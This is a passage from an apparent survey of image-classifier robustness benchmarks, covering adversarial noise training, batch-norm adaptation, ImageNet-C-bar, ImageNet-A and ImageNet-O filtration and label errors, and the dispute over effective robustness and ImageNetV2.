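Their second method, adversarial noise training, replaces the fixed Gaussian noise with noise from a small generator network. The generator, with parameters $\phi$, learns which kind of noise confuses the classifier most, while the classifier, with parameters $\theta$, learns to cope with it:

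$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a noise sample of fixed overall size. Ordinary adversarial training designs $\delta$ for each image separately. The generator must find one distribution $p_\phi$ that works on all images, so it can't exploit the details of any single image.

When the generator produced independent noise for each pixel, mCE was 62%. Rusak and colleagues also tried noise in which neighboring pixels are related, and mCE was 63%, or 61% with stylized images added to the training. They argued that this related noise was different enough from the test noise to make brackets unnecessary. That is doubtful, because accuracy on the three noise corruptions was 64–65%, almost the same as for the version with brackets, compared with 24–29% for a network with ordinary training. The related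 noise also raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, which Rusak and colleagues attribute to its resemblance to snow.

### Adjusting a network to the test images

Batch normalization standardizes a network's activations using their average and standard deviation. During training, the network computes these statistics from the current batch of images. After training, it normally uses fixed values from the training set, which can be badly wrong for foggy images.

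Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recompute the statistics from the test images. This needs no labels and no retraining. With only a few test images the new estimate is unreliable, so they combine it with the training value:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

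Here $n$ is the number of test images, and a larger $N$ gives more weight to the training average. With $N = 16$ and $n = 8$, the training average gets two-thirds of the weight. The same weights apply to the variances.

| Network | No adjustment | 8 images | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3% | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6% | 48.4% | 45.4% |

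After full adjustment, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than an unadjusted one trained with AugMix. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* independently reports large gains from the same technique. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a corrupted image often still contains the features the network relies on, but the network processes them on the wrong scale. Much of the error ImageNet-C measures could therefore be corrected without the network learning anything new about objects.

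Batch normalization causes only part of the problem. ResNet-50s built without it had an mCE of about 72%, better than the ordinary version but much worse than the adjusted one. Pretraining on Instagram photographs removed almost all the benefit of adjustment, with one ResNeXt-101 having an mCE of 51.7% before adjustment and 51.6% after.

These scores are not comparable with ordinary ImageNet-C scores, because in the original test a network classifies each image on its own. Here it receives a batch of images that all have the same corruption at the same severity, and full adjustment can use all 50,000 images in that group. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruptions and severities, the adjustment lowered error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

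Whether the grouping is fair depends on the use. A camera in a factory may have the same dirt on its lens all day, and a car's camera records hail in every frame during a hailstorm, but a website that receives photographs from thousands of strangers has no such groups. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for no adjustment, adjustment to eight images and full adjustment, so that results from different tests aren't compared. They also found that adjusting to only the image being classified, which requires no grouping, lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4%.

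### Resemblance to the test corruptions

Training on altered images raises another question about fairness, even if the network classifies every test image separately, because the alterations may resemble the test corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of operation, and overlaid the altered copies of each image as AugMix does. They then tested the networks on images with motion blur. Operations that move or bend the picture helped a lot, but operations that change its colors did not help. None of the networks had trained on motion blur, but several overlaid copies of a shifted picture look very much like it.

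To study this more generally, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure how similar two image changes are. They took a network with ordinary training and looked at the activations in its last hidden layer, written $\hat f(x)$ for an image $x$. They represent a change $t$, such as a rotation or a blur, by its average effect on these activations:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

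The distance between a training method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest augmentation among many random samples from the training method:

$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

They call this the minimal sample distance. They use the closest sample instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise. A method that only occasionally produces something like noise can therefore prepare a network for noise.

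Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine common image operations. They compared each network's error on a corruption with the distance between that corruption and the operations used in training. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, so networks tended to do better when their training included something similar to the test corruption. For example, solarizing, which inverts bright pixels, reduced the distance to impulse noise, and sideways shifts reduced the distance to motion blur. Distance did not predict error well for brightness, perhaps because brightness varies so much between ordinary photographs.

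This correlation does not show how the methods would do on unfamiliar corruptions, so Mintun and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-C-bar. They created 30 new corruptions and selected ten whose effects were far from those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and patterns of sine waves. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would have about the same error rate on both test sets, and they chose the corruptions before looking at the augmentation methods' results.

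Every augmentation method had higher error on the new set. The table gives plain average errors for ResNet-50, not mCE. The last column is the share of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remained on the new corruptions, calculated from the two errors. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image.

| Training method | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Improvement kept |
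|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| Stylized images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of their improvement, while Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it. Mintun and colleagues suggest that broader methods do better because their images are more likely to resemble any given new corruption. The new set was not simply harder, since a small vision transformer and several other robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation had about the same or lower error on it than on the original set.

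The remaining gains were uneven. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut error by 31 points on one wave pattern but by only about 2 on inverse sparkles. All the methods improved on blue sample noise, which is similar to impulse noise, so it may have been more familiar than the distance measure indicated. Excluding blue sample noise and checkerboards reduces AugMix's improvement from 5.3 points to 3.1 and leaves Patch Gaussian no better than ordinary training. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix still lowers error by 7.6 points, so its gain does not depend on the similarity between blue sample noise and impulse noise.

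### Were the training operations really separate from the test?

Hendrycks and his co-authors had anticipated the objection that their methods trained on the test corruptions. For AugMix, they removed the contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations (Cutout covers part of an image), and they added no noise or blur. They described the remaining operations as "disjoint" from the ImageNet-C corruptions, and later said the same of DeepAugment.

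The claim is correct about the operations but not about the images they produce. Rusak and colleagues had already pointed out in 2020 that posterizing looks similar to JPEG damage. AugMix's scores on individual corruptions also fit the criticism. Its largest improvement was on motion blur, which its shifted and overlaid copies resemble, where corruption error fell from 78% to 59%. Error on fog, which nothing in AugMix closely resembles, fell only from 66% to 65%.

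It is harder to tell what DeepAugment's images resemble. CAE is a compression network, but it did not reduce corruption error for JPEG compression, which went from 77% to 78%. EDSR, which enlarges small images, cut corruption error for pixelation from 77% to 46%. Resemblance could plausibly explain the EDSR result, but the CAE result shows that a network's purpose is a poor guide to what models will learn from its distorted images.

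The training still followed the published rule, and learning to handle blur from overlaid images is useful if the classifier will be used on blurry images. ImageNet-C-bar is also a demanding standard, since few real photographs have checkerboards or sine waves over them. The criticism mainly affects claims about unseen corruptions in general. A gain on ImageNet-C is good evidence that a method helps with similar corruptions, but it probably overstates how much the method helps with very different ones.

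Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions, like data, into two dissimilar groups, one for developing a method and one for the final test. ImageNet-C's four held-out corruptions were meant to be the development group, but they are too similar to the 15 test corruptions. For instance, speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions in the test.

### A family of corruption benchmarks

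The design of ImageNet-C is easy to copy because it needs only an existing labeled test set and code for corrupting the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C themselves. Researchers usually report average error on these sets without dividing by AlexNet's error.

Experiments on CIFAR-10-C's small images need much less compute, but their results may not carry over to ImageNet-C. In the AugMix experiments, AutoAugment, which searches for a good set of operations, had an error of 23.9% on CIFAR-10-C, while choosing randomly from the same operations gave 17.0%. On ImageNet-C, AutoAugment did better, with an mCE of 72.7% against 76.1% for random choices.

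In early 2020, Rusak and colleagues listed corruption benchmarks for handwritten digits (MNIST-C) and for object detection (Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C), where a program has to locate objects as well as name them. Other researchers adapted the corruptions for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. ModelNet40-C later applied the idea to 3D point clouds, and MedMNIST-C applied it to medical images. Newer benchmarks such as LAION-C (2025) and SwordBench (2026) still use the approach.

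*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations. It has separate rankings for corruptions and for two kinds of adversarial attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For attacks, it runs four methods in sequence and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail. For corruptions, it averages accuracy over all types and severities.

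Croce and colleagues run the standard tests on submitted models themselves, which reduces the small differences in procedure that make published mCE values hard to compare. They also mark entries that used extra training data. The mark does not cover altered copies of the original images, so an augmentation method whose images resemble the test corruptions would not receive it.

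## ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O: test sets of images that fooled a model

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary web photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong. They call these images natural adversarial examples because they chose them to cause errors, as an attacker would, but did not change any pixels. A training method can do well on ImageNet-C by producing images that resemble its corruptions, but that isn't possible with ImageNet-A because its photographs have no added corruptions to imitate. A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains images that belong to none of the classifier's classes but still get a confident label.

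### How adversarial filtration works

Adversarial filtration means building a test set by keeping only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. Researchers had already used it on language datasets, mostly to remove the easiest examples. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest ones, and they believe they were the first to collect an image dataset this way. They built ImageNet-A in five steps:

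1. Choose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that any confusion between them is a serious mistake. Mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers is forgivable, but calling a Persian cat a candle is not. They avoided rare classes, classes that had changed a lot since 2012 (such as "iPod"), common backdrops (such as "valley"), and groups that overlap (such as "bee" and "honeycomb").
2. Download photographs that users have tagged with these classes, from sources including iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo.
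3. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph (five patches and their mirror images). Discard the photograph if the networks get any crop right, or if either network gives the true class more than 15% confidence.
4. Keep at most 15 examples of each confusion. Without this limit, common confusions such as Persian cat and lynx would take up too much of the set.
5. Select the final images by hand, keeping clear photographs that show only one of the classes.

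Both ResNet-50s were trained on all 1,000 classes. One was then trained further on the 200 chosen classes, while the other's logits for the remaining 800 were ignored. The 15% rule removes near misses. If a network gives "lynx" 50% and the correct answer, "Persian cat", 20%, the photograph is removed even though the network's answer is wrong.

The researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs for the dragonfly class. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions left 1,452. The researchers then picked 80 by hand, about one in a thousand of the original photographs. ImageNet's own test images would have been too few, since the first filter would have left some classes with none. Graduate students spent several months on the hand selection, and they had to memorize the classes to spot photographs that showed more than one class.

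The finished set has 7,500 images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could label about 90% of them correctly. The gap between people and networks is partly a result of the selection method, because they filtered out photographs that the networks could recognize and then removed by hand those that people found unclear. The 90% figure is good evidence that the task is possible, but the gap doesn't reliably measure how far people outperform networks on photographs in general.

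### ImageNet-O and a detector that does no better than guessing

ImageNet-O applies the same idea to out-of-distribution detection. Earlier tests for ImageNet classifiers used textures, scenes or computer-generated blobs as the unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Ahmed and Courville, objected to such unrelated datasets and wanted unfamiliar images that differed from the training images mainly in what they showed.

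They started with the full ImageNet collection, whose builders had gathered all the images in the same way, and removed the images in the 1,000 standard classes. They ran a ResNet-50 on the rest, kept the images that it confidently assigned to one of those classes, and chose 2,000 clear ones by hand. One is a picture of a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which closely resembles ImageNet's "triceratops" class but does not belong to it.

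The familiar images in the test are ImageNet's validation images for 200 chosen classes, a different selection from ImageNet-A's. At 50 images per class, that makes 10,000 familiar images and 2,000 unfamiliar ones. The score is AUPR with the unfamiliar images as the positive class, so random guessing gets the share of positives:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 10{,}000} = 16.67\%$$

Using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a newly trained ResNet-50 as the detector gives an AUPR of 16.2%, slightly worse than guessing. The worst possible AUPR is about 9%, which would occur if every unfamiliar image had a higher MSP than every familiar one.

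In *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues report that none of three alternatives to the MSP detector helped much, even though the filter chose images specifically for their high MSP. The maximum-logit score was slightly worse than the MSP on average across more than ten networks. Adding a branch that learns to estimate confidence lowered ResNet-50's AUPR to 14.3%, and training the network to predict image rotations as well as classes left it at 16.2%.

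### What the networks scored

On regular ImageNet photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes, ordinary networks usually get at least 90% right. Guessing would get 0.5%. To compare training methods on ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 design and changed only how it was trained:

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training from scratch | 2.17% |
| Pretraining on Places365 scenes | 1.56% |
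| Adversarial training | 1.68% |
| Stylized images | 2.30% |
| AugMix | 3.8% |
| Cutout (covering part of each image) | 4.4% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 6.6% |
| CutMix (pasting part of one image into another) | 7.3% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.4% |

Training on stylized images and using AugMix had both substantially lowered error on ImageNet-C, but they raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 and about 1.6 percentage points, respectively. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that success on synthetic corruptions does not guarantee success on other kinds of distribution shift, and they recommend using ImageNet-A to test claims that it carries over.

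Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more, adding 9 points, but it uses about ten times as many images as ordinary ImageNet training. Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of the set, and it got less than 2% of the remaining images right. If the images had shared a simple visual quirk, the network would probably have learned to use it.

Changing the network's design had the largest effect. Squeeze-and-Excitation lets a network use information from the whole image to adjust the strength of its signals. Res2Net processes features at several scales within each layer. DeiT is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone, with heavy data augmentation.

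| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 15.4% |
| VGG-16 | 2.6% | 16.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 6.2% | 17.5% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% | 20.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

DeiT-small and Res2Net-50 have similar numbers of parameters, but DeiT-small scored 4.5 points higher. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the transformer architecture may not be the reason, because DeiT is trained with Mixup, which added about 4 points to ResNet-50's accuracy.

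AUPR on ImageNet-O improved much more slowly than accuracy on ImageNet-A. Even DeiT-base was only 8 points above guessing. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ResNet-50's AUPR to 21.9%, but ImageNet-21K includes ImageNet-O images, so that network had already trained on some of the images that were meant to be unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend training only on the 1,000 standard classes before testing on ImageNet-O.

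### Why errors by other networks are the key evidence

Filtering guarantees failure only for the networks used to filter the images. Suppose two classifiers each get 1,000 of the same 10,000 photographs wrong, with 400 errors in common. On a test set made from the first classifier's errors, the first would score 0% and the second 60%, though they are equally accurate on the full collection. The test would mostly show the first classifier's peculiarities. If they shared 950 errors, the second would score only 5%, and the test would show a weakness that both have.

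ImageNet-A's results look much more like the second case. DenseNet-121 was not used in the filtering, yet it misclassified about 98% of the images. Even DeiT-base, which has no convolutions, misclassified more than 70%. Hendrycks and colleagues call this transfer, and it is the basis for their claim that current networks share weaknesses.

Hendrycks and his colleagues had reason to doubt that the images would fool other models. According to earlier research they cite, most artificial adversarial examples fool only networks from the same family as the one they were made for. In language tests, examples that fooled BERT did not reliably fool GPT-1, a weaker model. The strict filter probably helped the images transfer, because each image had to fool two networks on ten crops each. This removed photographs that one network misread because of unlucky framing.

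### The mistakes behind the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described several recurring kinds of mistake. Some networks appeared to associate a class with objects that often surround it, labeling pictures of wood as nails, snow as shovels, and hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds. In other cases the networks relied too much on color or texture. One image was confidently misclassified as a banana, but changing its colors produced the correct label.

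A third kind of mistake was applying a visual pattern too broadly. Thin lines spreading out from a point could lead a network to predict "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders, and circles could lead it to predict "tricycle". Predictions could also be erratic. Classifiers labeled different pictures of a swimming alligator as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

These are informal observations, illustrated with heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a prediction. The researchers did not count how often each kind of mistake occurred, so we can't tell from the examples which is most common.

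### Selection against one model

Despite the strong transfer, the test is biased against networks that resemble ResNet-50, which tend to share more of its errors and score lower than their general ability deserves. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reported in *ImageNet-Hard* that a standard pretrained ResNet-50 got 0.21% on ImageNet-A, while AlexNet got 1.75%, even though ResNet-50 was ahead by almost 20 points on regular ImageNet images. The low score reflects the filter, since this was probably the same trained network that had been used for some of the filtering.

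Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by training a new ResNet-50 from scratch for their comparisons. It got 2.17%, slightly ahead of AlexNet, but the difference is only about 30 images out of 7,500. ResNet-18 got 1.15%, behind AlexNet, although it is 13 points more accurate on regular ImageNet. Differences among the weakest networks therefore mean very little. Res2Net-152 got 22.4% even though it is a modified ResNet, so resembling ResNet-50 does not always lead to a low score.

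The bias also affects the conclusion that better designs help more than data augmentation. Every training method in the comparison was applied to ResNet-50, the design used to filter the images. Changing the design improves a network but also makes it less like the one used for filtering. ImageNet-A can't separate these effects, so it may overstate the advantage of new designs.

Taesiri and colleagues' ImageNet-Hard dataset shows how large the bias can be. They took images from several ImageNet test sets and kept those that one version of OpenAI's CLIP got wrong in all 324 ways of zooming and cropping they tried. CLIP scored 1.86% on these images, and a version that takes larger images scored 2.02%. AlexNet, which is far less accurate than CLIP on regular ImageNet, scored 7.34%. A model of the same size from OpenCLIP, an independent family of CLIP models, scored 15.60%. The test can't show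 whether CLIP is worse than AlexNet at recognizing difficult images.

More systematic evidence comes from language datasets. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets with each of 18 models and compared how the models ranked. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. They also changed the rankings and especially lowered the scores of models built from the same pretrained network as the filter.

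Some of this instability may come from the tests' difficulty. On one dataset, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When scores are that close together, a few lucky answers can change the models' ranking. Phang and colleagues also found that the filter favored examples on which human annotators disagreed. They relied on automatic filtering alone, whereas people checked every image in ImageNet-A, so the results may not carry over directly. They urge researchers to consider these problems when comparing models on filtered tests, but do not reject such tests.

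### Clutter and framing

Another criticism concerns what makes the photographs difficult. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found that the objects in ImageNet-A were often smaller than those in ordinary ImageNet photographs, with more clutter around them or in unfamiliar settings, such as a stingray on a beach. They also made heatmaps of the regions behind the network's answers for 100 random images. In about 70% of the images it misclassified, these regions did not overlap with the object.

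To test whether the background was responsible, they asked ten volunteers to draw a box around the object in each image. They then gave classifiers only the contents of the box:

| Network | Original images | Cropped images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

AdvProp is a form of adversarial training designed to improve ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50's gain is the least reliable in the table because the images were selected for its failures. Its accuracy started at zero, so changing the images could only raise it. The gains for networks that weren't used to select the images are more convincing.

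Cropping removes the background, but it also makes the object larger when the image is resized for the network. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the object at roughly its original size. ResNet-50 then got 16.9%, so about two-thirds of its gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

Taesiri and colleagues found that enlarging every ImageNet-A image and cropping to the center raised ResNet-50's accuracy from almost zero to 14.58%, without anyone marking where the object was. This works because the objects tend to be in the middle. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 was about 25 points more accurate with center crops than with crops from the worst position, while the gap was 1 to 5 points on most of their other datasets. They warn that a new method could improve its ImageNet-A score by learning to zoom in on the center, without getting better at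 recognizing objects in unusual forms.

They also report that ResNet-50 could classify 66.7% of ImageNet-A correctly if it got credit for a right answer on any of the 324 framings. Allowing so many attempts inflates the score. There are only 200 possible labels, so a program that guessed a different one each time would always reach the correct one, and Taesiri and colleagues include this 100% baseline in their results. The center-crop result is much better evidence because the network gets only one attempt.

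Hendrycks and colleagues had already listed background cues as a failure mode, so the criticism is mainly about how much of the difficulty those cues explain. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the classifier is used. Many systems use a separate detector to find and crop objects before classification, and ImageNet-A exaggerates the problem for those systems. But a classifier that receives whole photographs has to handle small objects and clutter.

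Clutter doesn't explain all of the errors, either. Li and colleagues built a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus, from 3,286 images that ResNet-50 still got wrong after cropping. They restored enough background to make the objects about as prominent as in ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two trained people got 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600 images, while the best network got 49.6% on the whole set. Both people had scored at least 90% on regular ImageNet images of the same classes, so they also found these photographs harder, though the difficulty increased much more for networks.

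### Wrong labels

A filter that keeps a model's errors can't tell whether the model or the label is wrong. If a photograph tagged "ambulance" shows only a fire engine, a good classifier will answer "fire engine", and the filter will keep the photograph as a difficult one. The effect depends on how often mislabeled images pass the filter. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes it as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi\, c}{f}$$

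where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels before filtering, $f$ is the share of all images that pass, $c$ is the share of mislabeled images that pass, and $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels in the result.

Guo tested this on ImageNet's validation images, which other researchers had recently relabeled from scratch. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in one experiment got wrong, 61% had incorrect original labels.

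Guo then applied ImageNet-A's filter, using one ResNet-50 instead of two, to the 10,000 validation images in ImageNet-A's 200 classes. 2.3% of the images passed, and the share with wrong labels rose from 6.5% before filtering to 24.1% after. With these numbers, the formula gives $c$ = 8.5%, compared with about 1.9% for correctly labeled images, so a mislabeled image was between four and five times as likely to pass.

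The real ImageNet-A was also selected by hand, which seems to have removed most of these errors. An annotator who saw no model's answers checked 200 of its images for Guo and could judge 140 of them. Of those, 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). That rate is no higher than for ImageNet as a whole, and the interval includes the 6.5% rate for the same 200 classes.

The error rate ranges from 7% if the 60 undecided images are all counted as correct to 37% if they are all counted as wrong. It is a little surprising that so many were unclear in a set of photographs chosen for clarity, though this was one person's judgment. Two AI models that Guo used as judges flagged only 4.0% of a larger sample, but they missed nearly all the errors that the annotator found.

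Li and colleagues had already removed 127 bad examples, or 1.7% of the set, while preparing their cropped images. These images showed objects from several categories, or the volunteers could not recognize the object even when told the label. One image labeled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and one labeled "pretzel" contained no pretzel. Such errors hardly affect a comparison between scores of 2% and 28%, but they matter much more for a model that scores close to 90%, because many of its apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

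Hand selection does not always work this well. Taesiri and colleagues removed 2,280 images with doubtful labels from ImageNet-Hard and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. Guo checked the half of the set that came from ImageNet itself and found no correct label for 32% of the images.

Some of ImageNet-O's images are mislabeled, a problem Bitterwolf and colleagues tried to avoid with NINCO. Guo cites their inspection, which found that 20% of the images contain classes the networks were trained on. Such images pass the filter easily because a network can correctly recognize the objects in them with high confidence. These errors would limit even a perfect detector to an AUPR of about 87%, but the networks in the 2021 results were so far below this that wrong labels alone can't explain their scores.

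## ImageNet-R and the dispute over synthetic tests

AugMix lowered error on ImageNet-C but barely changed results on ImageNet-A. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap for most robustness methods of the time in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a much larger comparison that ran 204 ImageNet classifiers through 213 test conditions. They call a distribution shift synthetic if it was made by altering existing images, as in ImageNet-C, and natural if the test uses unmodified images. Gains on synthetic shifts rarely carried over to natural ones, so a model that improved on ImageNet-C might be little better on real photographs.

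An early version of that paper appeared online in late 2019. In June 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues disputed its conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduced DeepAugment. They showed that some of the synthetic methods did help on their new test sets, the best known of which is ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues then tested DeepAugment and ImageNet-R and added the results to the July 2020 version of their paper.

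### Effective robustness

Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so a higher score under distribution shift may only reflect higher ordinary accuracy. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models, which used no robustness method and no extra training data, and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy under the shift from its ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the difference between its actual accuracy under the shift and this prediction:

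$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is ordinary accuracy and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift. If standard models with the same ordinary accuracy as $f$ would get 40% on the shifted images and $f$ gets 45%, $f$'s effective robustness is 5 percentage points.

The curve is a straight line on a log-odds scale, where an accuracy $a$ becomes $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. On this scale, going from 95% to 96% is almost six times as large a gain as going from 50% to 51%. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it fitted the standard models best.

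Relative mCE was an earlier attempt at the same separation, but it favors weak networks. Effective robustness compares a weak network with equally weak networks, so AlexNet gets no credit for a small drop if those networks drop just as little.

A method can still raise effective robustness without being useful. One of the natural tests counts a video frame as correct only if the classifier also gets the nearly identical frames around it right. Adversarially trained models scored on average 6.7 points above the prediction on this test. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on it than an ordinary ResNet-50, because adversarial training had lowered their accuracy on all images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under the shift when a method is added to a model. A useful method should improve both effective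 and relative robustness.

The prediction also depends on the standard models following a steady trend, which they don't on ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to zero on it because of how Hendrycks and his co-authors filtered the images. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines, one on each side of ResNet-50.

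### ImageNetV2 and the size of its accuracy drop

The natural shift at the center of the dispute is ImageNetV2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built this test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. Researchers had been tuning networks on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade, and Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks' high accuracy would hold up on new images.

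Recht and colleagues downloaded photographs from Flickr that users had uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They then showed crowd workers grids of 48 candidate images for a class and asked them to select the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. For each class, they picked ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images, which gave a test set of 10,000 images.

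All the classifiers did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best network from 82.9% to 72.2%. The new scores were easy to predict from the old ones:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

ResNet-152, for example, had an original accuracy of 78.3%. The formula predicts 66.7%, and it got 67.0%.

The most recent networks lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking of networks hardly changed. If researchers had overfitted to the original test images, the most recent networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. They also found that small choices in selecting images had large effects. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched images than on the original set, but 2.1 points higher than on the original set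 when they took the ten images per class with the highest selection frequencies.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was flawed and that this explains most of the drop. They compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, their results match those of the rigged coins perfectly, but they will still land tails about half the time on later flips.

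Selection frequencies based on ten workers involve the same kind of luck. ImageNet's builders had already removed most of the unclear photographs from their collection, while the Flickr candidates still included many. If nine out of ten workers select a Flickr image, there is a fair chance that it is less clear than this suggests. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that with $n$ workers per image, a fraction

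$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

of the matched images has the intended distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest resembles the unfiltered Flickr pool. The number $k$ depends on the pool. With $k=4$, the value in their illustration, ten workers would give a set that is 71% as intended and 29% unfiltered.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the first measurement, ImageNetV2 had been slightly ahead, at 73% to 71%. Adjusting for the new frequencies reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. After further corrections for the chance error that remains even with 40 workers, they estimate that 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) are unexplained.

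This correction doesn't invalidate effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which measures how far a model is from the trend, regardless of the overall drop. But it makes ImageNetV2 a strange test for a robustness method. If most of the drop comes from photographs that are slightly less clear examples of their class, there may be little for better training to fix. Taori and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which people labeled both sets about equally well, so an ideal classifier should be able to close the gap. But Recht and colleagues could not identify what made the new images harder, and there is no obvious reason training on noise or distorted textures should help.

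### How weak was the link?

Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness on ImageNet-C-style corruptions and on ImageNetV2, leaving out the standard models. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

Results on other natural shifts were more mixed. The correlation with corruptions was 0.06 for ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied scenes, and 0.02 for ImageNet-A, but 0.60 and 0.50 for single frames from two video collections. The conclusion that synthetic robustness is "at most weakly predictive" of natural robustness therefore fits ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet much better than it fits video frames, which often have motion blur and compression damage.

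Some individual corruptions were better predictors than the average. Effective robustness to altered brightness had a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness was 0.28 points below the trend on ImageNetV2, so the correlation doesn't mean that brightness training helps.

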